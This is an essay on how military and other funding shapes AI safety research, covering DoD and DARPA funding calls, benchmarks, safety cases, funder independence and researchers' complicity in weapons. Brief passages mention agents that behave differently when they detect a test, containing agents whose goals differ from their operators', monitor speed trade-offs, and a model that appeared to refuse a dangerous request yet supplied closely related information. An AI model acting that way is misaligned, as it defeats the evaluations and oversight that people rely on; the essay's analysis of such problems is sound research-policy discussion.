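The protesters at MIT mostly argued about projects that already existed. A sponsor can also influence which projects researchers start, and how they carry them out. Take the professor who studies why an image model mistakes one kind of vehicle for another, and suppose the DoD pays for her work. It could steer her in four ways:

- She might have preferred to study why models misread X-rays, but chose vehicles because there was money for them.
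- She might do exactly what she had planned, but write in her proposal that it will help the military recognize targets.
- The DoD might judge her method by how many enemy vehicles the model misses. A humanitarian group would care more about how many civilian cars it mistakes for military ones, and a method can do well on one count and badly on the other.
- Her students will learn to work on military problems, and some of them will later run laboratories of their own.

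Redescribing research may change only the paperwork, as DoD officials admitted under the Mansfield Amendment. The Soviet government expected research to have practical uses, and the more successful Soviet scientists also learned to describe their basic research in Communist terms, according to Wolfe's *Defending Cold War Science*. The other three kinds of steering affect the research itself, but they are much harder to prove.

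### Changing researchers or choosing them

Suppose 20 of 100 robotics laboratories already work on navigation without satellite signals, and DARPA funds 15 of those 20. Every paper that thanks DARPA will then be about navigation because DARPA chose laboratories already doing the work it wanted, not because any laboratory changed its topic. That pattern could be mistaken for strong evidence of steering.

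A researcher who wonders whether the money will change her can't find out from the papers. That matters less to the field, because a sponsor can redirect it without changing anyone's mind. The 15 laboratories can now hire more students and buy better robots than the other 85, so in ten years there will probably be more experts on navigation and fewer on everything else.

Separating the two effects would require comparing researchers who narrowly won an award with similar researchers who narrowly lost, to see whether the winners' topics moved further from their earlier work. Nobody appears to have done this for defense-funded AI research. AI Forge might eventually make the comparison possible if DARPA released its applicant rankings, though a few awards a year would be a very small sample.

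### Did the military redirect American physics?

In a 1987 article, the historian Paul Forman made the best-known case that defense money steered what researchers studied. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, summarized Forman's figures in a lecture at MIT. American funding for basic physics research grew by a factor of 25 in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, 96% of the money for basic physics at universities came from defense-related agencies. By 1954 it was 98%, even though Congress had created the civilian NSF in the meantime. These percentages include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex.

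Forman argued that military funding had distorted the scientific agenda. Wolfe thinks he was partly right, and adds that most of the money came with strings attached even when the agencies kept their distance. Kevles gives a more favorable account of the same years in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agrees that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but thinks physics "flourished" under them and became more diverse. The growth included microelectronics, which had obvious military uses, and high-energy particle physics, which was much less connected to weapons.

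Both historians can be right about the facts. They disagree partly about what physics should be compared with. Anyone who says military money distorted physics needs some idea of how the field would otherwise have developed, and physics has no natural course that it follows without funding. Without the Cold War, physicists might have studied different things, but there would also have been far fewer of them, with much smaller machines. A civilian agency or a company would have had its own preferences too. The claim that military money distorts research is therefore useful only if the person making it names the alternative. For an AI safety researcher, that might be an NSF grant, a foundation's money or a job at an AI company.

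The effect on training is easier to see. After World War II, the number of physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in all fields combined, according to Kaiser. Population growth doesn't explain this, because the share of Americans of the usual age for graduate school was falling at the time. Kaiser attributes the boom to deliberate policies and incentives. When it ended, doctorates fell more sharply in physics than in other fields. Veterans' benefits and the shock of the first Soviet satellite also raised enrollment, so defense money wasn't the only cause. But a student who spends five years learning a subject tends to stay with it, so the influence of defense money can outlast the grants.

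Physics is an imperfect guide to AI because AI safety researchers have more sources of funding. A physicist in 1954 who disliked military priorities had almost nowhere else to apply. In contrast, the DoD supplies less than half of federal money for university computer science, and AI safety researchers can also apply to foundations and companies. Compared with physics, defense sponsors will probably more often select researchers who already want to study their topics, and less often change what researchers study.

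Wolfe also warns against explaining research only by "following the money". Historians who do this look mainly at fields the military cared about, and may treat all other research as innocent. But many scientists without defense grants shared their government's aims. The same is likely true of AI researchers today, some of whom want the United States to stay ahead of China whoever pays them. Research steered by defense money can still be good research. An essay in the magazine The Point disputes the Faustian version of this history, in which corrupt funding must also corrupt the knowledge it produces.

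### What the DoD asks researchers for

Widder and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of military funding for AI research. They started with 46,175 funding calls from the federal government's grants website and kept the 9,292 that came from the DoD. After discarding everything that wasn't a PDF, they had 7,187 documents, dating from late 2007 to late 2023.

There were too many calls to read them all closely, so they used software to decide where to look. They built a searchable database and grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters (usually the year), which let them follow the same program from year to year. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages into themes by the words that tend to occur together. They then read three basic research programs in depth, along with a selection of DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield.

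The US Department of Defense asks for military relevance even when it funds basic research. For example, the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports individual professors, invites "blue sky" research but also requires a link to national security and lists training students "for the defense workforce" among its aims. In another basic research call, the Army Research Office suggested that work on laser sensing could support "field artillery targeting". Other calls cover both basic and applied research, with little indication of which is which.

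None of this breaks the DoD's own rules for basic research, so the study is more useful as a warning to professors who assume that a basic research grant has no military purpose. Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to think about their problems as the DoD does because that improves their chances of funding, and that the label "basic" lets them avoid asking what the work is for.

They also identify a recurring argument that they call "one small problem". The DoD praises a method, admits that it doesn't yet work under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. In a 2021 funding call, for instance, the DoD praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) at games such as chess, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Whenever researchers solve one problem, there is another to fix, so the argument can justify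 funding indefinitely.

The most interesting example for AI safety is deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models. In 2017 and 2018, DoD officials wrote of its "crippling fragility", and several calls for proposals prohibited its use. By about 2020, officials were treating its military use as inevitable, although they still described many of the same flaws. One call cited the success of self-driving cars and then noted that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat deep learning. Another predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but also said that deep learning offered few guarantees about its behavior.

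These flaws are now a large part of the AI safety agenda. A safety researcher may see fragility as a reason to delay adoption until someone has fixed it, but in these calls it is a reason to fund more research toward adoption. The difference matters most if the research fails, because someone who discovers that a flaw can't be fixed has learned something very important about safety but hasn't given the sponsor what it asked for.

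Researchers also influence the DoD. Its funding calls followed academic fashion, featuring control theory in the late 2000s, network science from about 2012, and then AI. One social science program changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a popular algorithm. Widder and colleagues describe a "mutual enlistment", in which academics supply the methods and the DoD supplies the problems. DARPA's Mind's Eye program, announced in 2010, is an example. Computer vision researchers were already good at identifying objects. DARPA wanted a camera for unmanned vehicles that could recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what would happen next. Although recognizing actions is a respectable scientific problem, DARPA chose which actions researchers should work on.

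The study relies on funding calls, which show what an agency hopes to buy but not who won the money or what they published. A professor may promise help with targeting and then write a paper on general statistics. Widder and colleagues describe their readings as indicative and don't claim to measure how common anything is. They are also openly critical of the military, which may have affected which passages they chose.

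A bigger problem is that the study doesn't compare DoD grant calls with civilian ones. Most grant calls, and most scientific papers, praise earlier work and then point out a gap, so the "one small problem" argument may be just as common at NSF or the National Institutes of Health. The original collection included calls from across the federal government, so the researchers could have checked this by applying the same methods to calls from civilian agencies. Without that check, the study is good evidence of what the DoD wants, but not of how much its money changes what researchers do.

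Sireesh Gururaja, a co-author, says in the acknowledgments that military money partly supports his work, though not this project. He still criticized his sponsor, which is a small piece of evidence against the cruder fears about military funding.

### Who decides what counts as progress

In an earlier study, published in 2023, Gururaja and four colleagues, including Widder, interviewed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. They concluded, as Widder and colleagues summarize it, that the field's direction and culture changed when the DoD moved from "patient" funding to an emphasis on benchmarks.

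A benchmark is a shared set of test problems with an agreed scoring method. It lets a program manager compare ten teams without relying on their own accounts of their progress. DARPA had good reason to want this, since its speech program of the 1970s ended in a dispute over whether anyone had met the goals. But a benchmark also discourages work on anything it doesn't score. If it measures only accuracy, a team that spends a year making its system easier to understand will fall behind a team that doesn't. Other researchers may then adopt the same test, including some who have never taken defense money.

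Interviews can reveal this kind of change better than funding documents, because researchers can describe work they stopped doing. But they may misremember, or blame a funder for changes that would have happened anyway. For example, language researchers had scientific reasons to like benchmarks, and companies use them as heavily as the DoD does.

In its first list of AI Forge challenges, DARPA wants researchers to measure interpretability methods with "mission-relevant benchmarks". This could improve interpretability research, where people often judge an explanation by whether it sounds plausible. The effect on the field will depend on the mission. Almost every safety researcher would want to do well on a test of whether an analyst can predict when a model will fail. But a test of how quickly an operator accepts a correct recommendation might lead researchers to produce explanations that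 persuade people without helping them notice mistakes. DARPA itself warns against fluent explanations that are unfaithful to what the model did.

### Which safety problems suit a military sponsor?

DARPA is unusually direct about using AI Forge to steer research. It writes that the focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that are also vital for national security. DARPA hopes to make problems in these areas less risky to work on so that AI companies will invest in them.

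There is no evidence yet that this ambition has succeeded. The awards are small compared with the budgets of the largest AI companies. Eight of the companies also helped DARPA agree on the challenges, so if the companies invest in those challenges, they may only be following priorities they already had.

The table judges how well several safety problems fit AI Forge's first list.

| Safety problem | Fit | Reason |
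| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that behave differently when they detect a test | Good | The DoD can't rely on tests that an agent can game |
| Containing an agent whose goals may differ from its operator's | Good | DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy |
| Models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help | Good, with tension | DARPA wants this when stakes are high, but also wants systems that act faster than people can supervise |
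| Harm from a system that does what its operator wants | Poor | DARPA defines success by the operator's intent |
| Showing that nobody should field a certain kind of system | Poor | DARPA wants to make wider use possible |
| Preventing accidents jointly with Chinese laboratories | Poor | The DoD restricts foreign partners |

The DoD doesn't forbid work just because it is a poor fit. A researcher could use other money to study misuse by operators, or include a pessimistic finding in an AI Forge paper. The risk is that problems in the lower half of the table get fewer researchers because those in the upper half come with computers, students and grants. That would matter less if foundations and civilian agencies deliberately funded the work the military leaves out.

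Defense money can also steer research on a problem that fits safety researchers' goals well. DARPA wants researchers to build controls that can correct an agent while it is running "without degrading mission performance". Suppose one monitor stops 99% of dangerous actions but makes the agent wait ten seconds each time, and another stops 90% with no delay. A hospital might choose the first, while a team defending a ship against missiles might need the second. If researchers develop only the fast kind, the hospital will later have only the less effective monitor to choose from. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing how safety changes with speed, not just the result at the sponsor's preferred speed.

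In a 2022 call for methods that combine machine learning with logical reasoning, quoted by Widder and colleagues, DARPA said trust was "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". Safety researchers usually want people to trust a system only as much as is justified, but a sponsor that has already decided to adopt the system has a reason to prefer results that increase trust.

### Does "safety" come to mean something weaker?

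In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has changed, and that this makes military AI more dangerous. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They defend the DoD's older safety standards and mainly blame AI companies and AI safety organizations for the change.

In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. Engineers turn this into a threshold and then have to show that a specific system, in a specific setting, stays below it. The argument and evidence for this are called a safety case. Industrial standards, for example, set thresholds for how often a protective function may fail when needed, from one time in ten at the lowest grade to one in 10,000 at the highest.

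Khlaaf and West say AI companies still use established safety terms but have dropped the thresholds that went with them. Companies run general tests of what a model can do, or ask people to provoke harmful answers, and present the results as evidence of safety. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular design for particular conditions. A model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can pick out a military target. A company may also promise that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what that means or how unlikely it has to be. Military buyers who know the older meaning of "safety case" could then think a system has passed a much stricter test than it has.

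They argue that competition with China makes this worse by giving companies and officials an excuse to accept more risk. They cite Task Force Lima, a DoD group set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defense. It tested general capabilities rather than using traditional safety methods, and the DoD followed it with an office for rapid experimentation. They also fear that low military standards will spread to civilian systems such as power grids, since military and civilian standards influence each other.

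Alignment researchers can reasonably reply that the older safety methods work best when engineers can specify what a system should do and list the ways it can fail, which is very hard for a model that accepts almost any instruction. The older methods also assume that a system behaves in use as it did in testing. A model that can recognize a test breaks that assumption, so counting its failures in the laboratory won't reliably show how often it will fail in use. On this view, research on alignment and deception supplies evidence that traditional safety cases would otherwise lack. Khlaaf and West accept part of this argument, saying that applying systematic safety thinking to capability tests can be constructive.

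Under the traditional approach, engineers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, in conditions that match real use, to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. For a limit of one in ten, they need only 29. Nobody can stage 30,000 realistic battles, and Parnas made a similar objection to missile defense software in 1985. A company might conclude that the standard is unreasonable for AI, but Khlaaf and West would conclude that the military shouldn't use the system for tasks that require that level of safety. Many alignment researchers would agree with them.

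The reply therefore justifies new methods but not lower thresholds. AI Forge could help develop those methods, because DARPA wants tests that predict how an agent will perform in use, as part of a broader case for relying on it. Even with a perfect test, someone would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable. Khlaaf and West want that decision to come from public debate and elected institutions, with technical experts only measuring the risk. A researcher with DoD funding can keep to that role by stating which use she tested, how often the system failed and who would be harmed, without calling the system safe.

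## Is defense money a greater threat to independence than other money?

Researchers should be free to publish findings their funder dislikes, such as that an AI system fails too often. Opponents of defense funding worry that researchers who accept it would lose this freedom. But every large source of money for AI safety has its own interests. Some of the money comes from companies that sell AI models, much of the rest comes from people who got rich from technology, and civilian agencies answer to politicians. A researcher who turns down the DoD will usually depend on one of these sources instead.

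### Five tests

The table compares four kinds of funder on five tests of independence. It shows typical terms, but individual agreements can be much better or worse.

| | Defense agencies | AI companies | Foundations | Civilian public funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the question? | The program manager at DARPA; more often the researcher at the military research offices | The company, unless it gives without conditions | The researcher, within the donor's interests | Usually the researcher, with expert review |
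| Who can delay or block publication? | Usually nobody for a campus grant; a contracting officer under some contracts | Depends on the agreement | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |
| Who can end the funding? | The agency or Congress | The company | The donor | The agency or the legislature |
| How much of the budget depends on one source? | Very little for most safety nonprofits; a lot for some university laboratories | A lot for groups that companies pay to test models | A lot for many safety nonprofits | A lot for many professors |
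| Can the researcher criticize the funder? | Usually, but critics have reason to fear for later awards | Yes on paper, but the company can withhold its next model | Yes, but there are few other donors to turn to | Usually, though political pressure is growing |

Defense money limits researchers' choice of question more than other money does, at least in DARPA's programs, but it leaves them largely free to publish if it comes as an ordinary campus grant. Company money is the greatest threat to independence for researchers who study that company's models. Foundation money leaves many nonprofits dependent on one or two donors.

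### Company money

Many computer science professors have taken money from large technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received such money at some point. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had. Counting doctoral funding and past jobs as well, 32 of those 33 had a financial tie to one of the companies.

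The 52% is quite uncertain, because funding was unknown for 118 of the 267 professors in the full sample. The true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The result for ethics researchers doesn't set them apart either, since the figure was 58% both for them and for all AI professors. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite universities don't represent the whole field. Their data are also now more than six years old.

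Abdalla and Abdalla also didn't test whether the money changed anyone's findings. They argue that it probably does by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry, which boasted that its research council had paid for nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. The public learned of the industry's motives only because lawsuits exposed its internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla had far less evidence of this kind about technology companies.

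Medicine has stronger evidence because reviewers can compare many similar studies by who paid for them. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies, those sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions overall. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

The closest parallel in AI safety is a company that pays outsiders to test its own model. A professor with a Google grant to study another developer's model faces a similar but much weaker threat to their independence.

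### Foundation money

Independent AI safety groups rely heavily on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' preferences affect what Coefficient can support. For example, Good Ventures was for a time reluctant to fund right-of-center work on AI policy, and later agreed to consider such proposals case by case. Coefficient has been working with more donors, which should reduce any one donor's influence.

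A donor can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a major source of AI safety grants in 2022. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of the grants it had promised. The recipients had not displeased the donor, and their grant agreements could not have protected them.

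The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify, because it is a charity that controls an AI company. It pledged $1 billion in grants in March 2026 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Much of its wealth, then roughly $130 billion, is a 26% stake in OpenAI (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*). The foundation therefore gets richer when OpenAI does well.

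In 2026 it gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Another division of SecureBio tests whether AI models, including OpenAI's, could help someone make a biological weapon. According to SecureBio's *Building a Three-Day Early Warning*, the money can pay only for detecting pathogens, and staff remain free to research, publish and say what they like. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets.

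Jeff Kaufman, who leads the detection division, has explained publicly why he took the money. His best evidence that the testers had stayed independent was their assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, while the foundation was still deciding on the grant. They reported that the model sometimes seemed to refuse a dangerous request but then solved a closely related problem, giving the user much the same information. This is good evidence that nobody suppressed a damaging result. It can't rule out that the testers were slowly becoming more generous, which Kaufman said was the real worry. He was also judging his own organization.

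Kaufman was more concerned about access. OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 assessment, as companies typically do. Companies also decide who can test a model before release, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may get worse access next time. Separate bank accounts can't fix this, so he would prefer a law that requires companies to give evaluators access.

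Kaufman estimated that refusing money connected with OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months, and that refusing money connected with any AI company would have made it extremely hard to raise enough. He counted gifts from Anthropic employees as connected money, and probably Coefficient Giving's money too, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Before the OpenAI Foundation's grant, Open Philanthropy had given SecureBio $4 million over three years (*SecureBio — General Support*, 2024) and $3.43 million for the detection program (*SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*). The new grant is more than twice those two combined, and SecureBio plans to spend it over about a year, so the detection division will soon need another large grant from the OpenAI Foundation or a new donor. One critic told Kaufman that a multi-year grant would have left SecureBio more independent.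 Kaufman replied that he hadn't asked for one, and that this might have been a mistake.

### Civilian public money

Britain has the clearest example of civilian public money for alignment. The government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams from 42 countries proposed their own projects. The institute's staff helped the 101 shortlisted teams improve their plans, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. The winners include teams at Stanford, Yale and MIT, so an American professor who declines defense money could apply. The £27 million may also have to cover later rounds.

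But some of the project's money is private. Its partners include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, along with several foundations and the Canadian and Australian governments. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. A researcher who wants no ties to AI companies would have to check who funded her grant.

In the United States, the independence of NSF grants depends largely on peer review, and the White House wants to reduce its role. In May 2026 its budget office, the OMB, and 41 other departments and agencies proposed new rules for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Three of the changes would directly affect researchers' independence:

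- Senior political appointees would have to approve all new awards, according to McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*, a law firm's analysis. The reviewers' recommendations would be only advisory, according to the advocacy group Research!America (2026).
- An agency could end a grant because it no longer served the "national interest", with few protections for the recipient, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*.
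- Researchers could spend grant money on publication costs only if the grant required publication and the agency had approved the cost in advance, according to NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*. They could still publish, but they might need other money for the fees.

Congress barred OMB from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). More than 100 organizations complained in a letter that NSF had proposed similar rules, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). NSF already requires recipients to certify that they won't take part in a "discriminatory prohibited boycott", according to Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities*. Civilian funding is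 therefore no longer a reliable way to avoid political conditions. OMB's rule would apply to grants across the government, so it would not make DoD grants any freer, but it would remove part of NSF's advantage over them.

### How reliable is defense money?

The DoD has ended some research suddenly. In 2008 it set up the Minerva Research Initiative to fund university social science on security questions. In March 2025 it scrapped its entire social science portfolio to concentrate on military technology, according to a press release reprinted in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025). The cuts stopped 91 studies, including all of Minerva, according to Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*, which quotes the journal Science. One Minerva researcher objected in Breaking Defense (2025) that the program was a cheap source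 of useful research, including work on how troops could better interact with AI.

The first Trump administration had already tried to end Minerva in 2020, when the program had 23 projects under way, Inside Higher Ed reported. A machine learning researcher is probably safer from such cuts, because the DoD dropped social science in favor of fields like hers. But the DoD's preferences within AI can also change quickly, as its reversal on deep learning showed.

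In 2019 the DoD tried to disband JASON, a group of scientists who had given it independent and sometimes critical advice for years, according to NPR's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020). JASON survived by moving to the Department of Energy. The article doesn't show that JASON's criticism was the reason, but a researcher who wants to tell the DoD that its AI doesn't work would be wise to have another source of income.

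A laboratory can lose civilian as well as defense funding over a dispute it has nothing to do with. In April 2025 the government froze $2.2 billion of Harvard's research funding after the university rejected government demands over the treatment of Jewish students. A judge struck down the freeze in September. The following February the DoD said it would stop sending officers to study at Harvard and declined to say whether the university's defense research was also at risk, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Defense Department cuts academic ties with Harvard*. Harvard had received about $300 million from the DoD over the previous five fiscal years, and more from the civilian National Institutes of Health (NIH).

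Defense and civilian agencies have also both tried to cut overhead payments. These cover shared costs such as buildings, computing and administration, and each university negotiates its own rate. At a 60% rate, a project with $1 million in direct costs brings the university another $600,000. Under a 15% cap, it would bring $150,000 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap*). The DoD announced such a cap in June 2025, after NIH, the Department of Energy and NSF had each tried one. Universities sued every time. In the DoD case, the judge complained that the government had announced an unlawful policy "for the fourth time" (Murphy, 2025, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief*).

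He struck down the DoD's cap that October, according to AAU's *Federal Court Vacates DOD Indirect Cost Cap Policy and Grants Declaratory Judgment*. The government moved to drop its appeal in February 2026, and by April the universities had won all four cases, according to ACE's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026). Universities have kept their negotiated rates, and OMB's proposed rule would not change how they negotiate those rates. Defense money was therefore no less reliable than civilian federal money on overhead.

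The DoD still pays for long university projects. In fiscal 2026 it chose 20 teams to share $150 million over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. Most philanthropic grants are shorter, but the later DoD payments depend on the teams' progress and on Congress providing the money.

### Does mixing funders protect independence?

A laboratory with several funders can more easily survive the loss of one. For example, a laboratory might have four equal funders, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four will withdraw that year is one in 10,000, while a laboratory with only one such funder has a one in ten chance of losing all its funding. The head of the laboratory with four can also risk offending any one of them, because she would lose at most a quarter of the budget. But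 the chance of losing at least one of the four is 34%, so her laboratory will have to cope with smaller cuts more often.

The calculation fails if the funders tend to withdraw together. One administration tried to cut overhead on grants from the DoD, NSF and the Department of Energy within a few months, so a professor funded by all three could have lost money from each. Similarly, if an AI safety nonprofit is funded by the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic employees and Coefficient Giving, a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt the first two badly and might affect the third. DoD money could make such a nonprofit more secure, since Congress doesn't base the defense budget on the value of AI companies. But a professor who already depends on federal grants would gain more security from a foundation than from the DoD.

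Adding other funders to a project doesn't remove the restrictions one funder places on it. If three funders pay for the same experiment and one of them must approve the paper, the researcher needs its approval however little it contributed. The DoD's ban on working with listed foreign institutions also applies however small its share of the funding. Researchers can keep one funder's restrictions off work that others pay for by giving each funder a separate project, with its own data and staff.

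Funders can also pool their money before it reaches researchers. In the Alignment Project, the institute makes the grants, so OpenAI can't easily punish a team whose paper it dislikes. OpenAI could withdraw from the next round, but that would cost the whole program about a fifth of its money and attract attention. But pooling makes all the applicants depend on one institute's judgment.

### Is a buyer safer than a seller?

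Some researchers prefer defense money to company money because the DoD doesn't sell the models they study. This is a good argument when they study a commercial model the DoD might buy. If they discover that the model leaks secrets, the company may lose a sale, but the DoD avoids a bad purchase. The DoD therefore has good reason to want the finding, though it may want to keep it from adversaries.

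The argument that defense money threatens independence less because the DoD has nothing to sell is much weaker once the DoD has committed itself to a system. Officials who have promised Congress that an AI targeting system works will not welcome evidence that it doesn't. Companies also have some interest in bad news, because a flaw that outsiders find before release is cheaper to fix than one that customers find later. A researcher should therefore ask who would be embarrassed by the worst result she might get, and try not to depend on them.

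AI Forge complicates the comparison between defense money and other money because it brings companies that sell AI models into a defense program. A Department of War announcement lists it at $40 million under an agreement with NSF. According to DARPA, a forum of industry, university and government participants will "identify, fund, and manage" the projects. Even with this mix of funders, a team that finds a serious flaw in a member company's model could upset the company that made it, the agency that wants to use it, and some of the people who choose the next round of projects.

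The companies' involvement could still help, since academics can rarely study the best models closely without it. Before signing, an applicant could ask for written answers on whether a company can see results before publication, whether it can withdraw its model during the project, and whether its representatives vote on awards to teams that have criticized it.

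## Are researchers complicit in later weapons built on their work?

A researcher can stay independent of her sponsor and publish everything she finds, and still learn years later that her method has become part of a weapon. The case for holding her responsible has four premises:

1. She contributed to a military capability.
2. Someone used the capability wrongly.
3. She could have foreseen this.
4. Anyone who makes a foreseeable contribution to wrongdoing is partly responsible for it.

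If all four are true, she is partly responsible. The people who built and used the weapon are still to blame, and she may have had good enough reasons for what she did.

### Helping the weapon or helping the wrong

Suppose an army uses an image model to pick out enemy vehicles, and a published robustness method helps the model recognize them in rain and under camouflage. The method is part of the weapon, but it doesn't necessarily contribute to every wrong the army commits with that weapon.

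Research on reliability tends to reduce the harm a system does by accident and increase the harm people can do with it on purpose. A researcher who makes a military model more reliable makes it less likely to mistake a family's car for a military truck, but she also makes a commander better at hunting refugees if he uses it for that. A researcher deciding whether to help an army should therefore ask whether she is more worried that it will harm people by mistake or on purpose.

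Her work may also affect whether the army uses the model at all. Suppose an early version would have hit civilians in 5% of strikes, so the army held it back. Her method cuts the rate to 1%, and the army then carries out 1,000 strikes with the model, ten of which hit civilians by mistake. She made the model much safer but still contributed to those ten strikes, unless the model replaced a form of attack that would have harmed more civilians.

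A weapon may draw on hundreds of papers, so the size of a researcher's contribution matters too. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, grade contributions partly by how much the wrong depended on them. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the example of a backup assassin who never has to fire but whose contribution was potentially essential, because the first assassin might have failed. Similarly, a robustness method that engineers could have replaced with another still contributes to the weapon, but less than it would if there were no substitute.

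### Was the use wrong?

Most people accept that some military force is justified, so a researcher isn't complicit in wrongdoing simply because soldiers use her work. The philosopher John Forge still objects to weapons research in *Designed to Kill* (2012). He argues that weapons designers create the means to harm people, and that a good cause can't justify this because a design can outlast the cause. Mikhail Kalashnikov, for example, fought the German invaders before he designed his rifle for the Soviet army. Rebels, criminals and child soldiers in many countries have since used it.

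The usual reply is that a country under unjust attack may defend itself, and someone has to supply the means. If a soldier may fire a weapon in a just war, it is odd to forbid an engineer to design it. But a researcher usually helps an army years before anyone knows which wars it will fight, so she has to judge how the army will behave for as long as her work is useful, which is much harder than judging one war.

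The reply is weaker for published research. A secret design mainly helps the country that paid for it, while an open method also helps that country's enemies, including any who attack it unjustly. Forge's point that designs outlast the cause they were made for therefore applies strongly to open AI research. His more basic objection doesn't apply to a Trojan detector, because nobody designs one to harm people.

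### Could she have known?

Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or "could and should have known", that they were contributing to something wrong. People can't be expected to know what they couldn't have found out, so a mathematician isn't to blame for failing to predict a weapon that depends on someone else's later discovery. But a researcher can't excuse herself by not reading her sponsor's documents.

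The intended military use is sometimes clear from the funding call. In one call described by Widder and colleagues, the Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate asked for methods to train target recognition on synthetic images and for sensors that hand targets over to weapons automatically. Anyone who applied for that money could foresee how the Air Force would use the results.

Complicity is harder to assess when a researcher foresees only in general terms how her work could be used. A robustness researcher knows that armies want reliable image recognition and that armies sometimes kill people unlawfully, but she can't predict any particular strike. An arms dealer who knows equally little about his customers' plans isn't innocent, but people who make faster chips or teach statistics have the same general knowledge. That knowledge therefore supports only a weak claim of complicity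 unless something connects the researcher more closely to the army.

### Taking part and knowingly helping

As it stands, the fourth premise makes far too many people responsible. It would make a power company responsible for its customers' crimes, for example, because the company can foresee that some customers will commit them. Philosophers have proposed different ways to narrow the premise.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for what others do as part of it, whether or not their own part makes a difference. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, illustrates this with the Allied firebombing of Dresden. About 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 bombers, and just as many people would have died if one bomber had stayed behind. If making no difference were an excuse,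 every airman could have used it, and none would have been accountable.

For Kutz, taking part means intending to do one's share of something a group is doing together. A researcher on a DARPA grant is a hard case because she has agreed to do her share of a program meant to make AI usable by the military, but not of any particular attack. The blog post mentions a similar case, a reporter traveling with an army unit when it kills a civilian. Both are connected to the group, but it isn't clear that either takes part in Kutz's sense.

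Lepora and Goodin think knowingly helping is enough, even if the helper doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in the act. The help must have a causal effect, or at least be able to have one, as they explain in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their own. The online summary gives their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

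The helper's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and on what she knew or should have known. Badness is how bad the wrong she helped with was. Her contribution depends on how essential her help was, how close it was to the harm and whether she could take it back, among other things.

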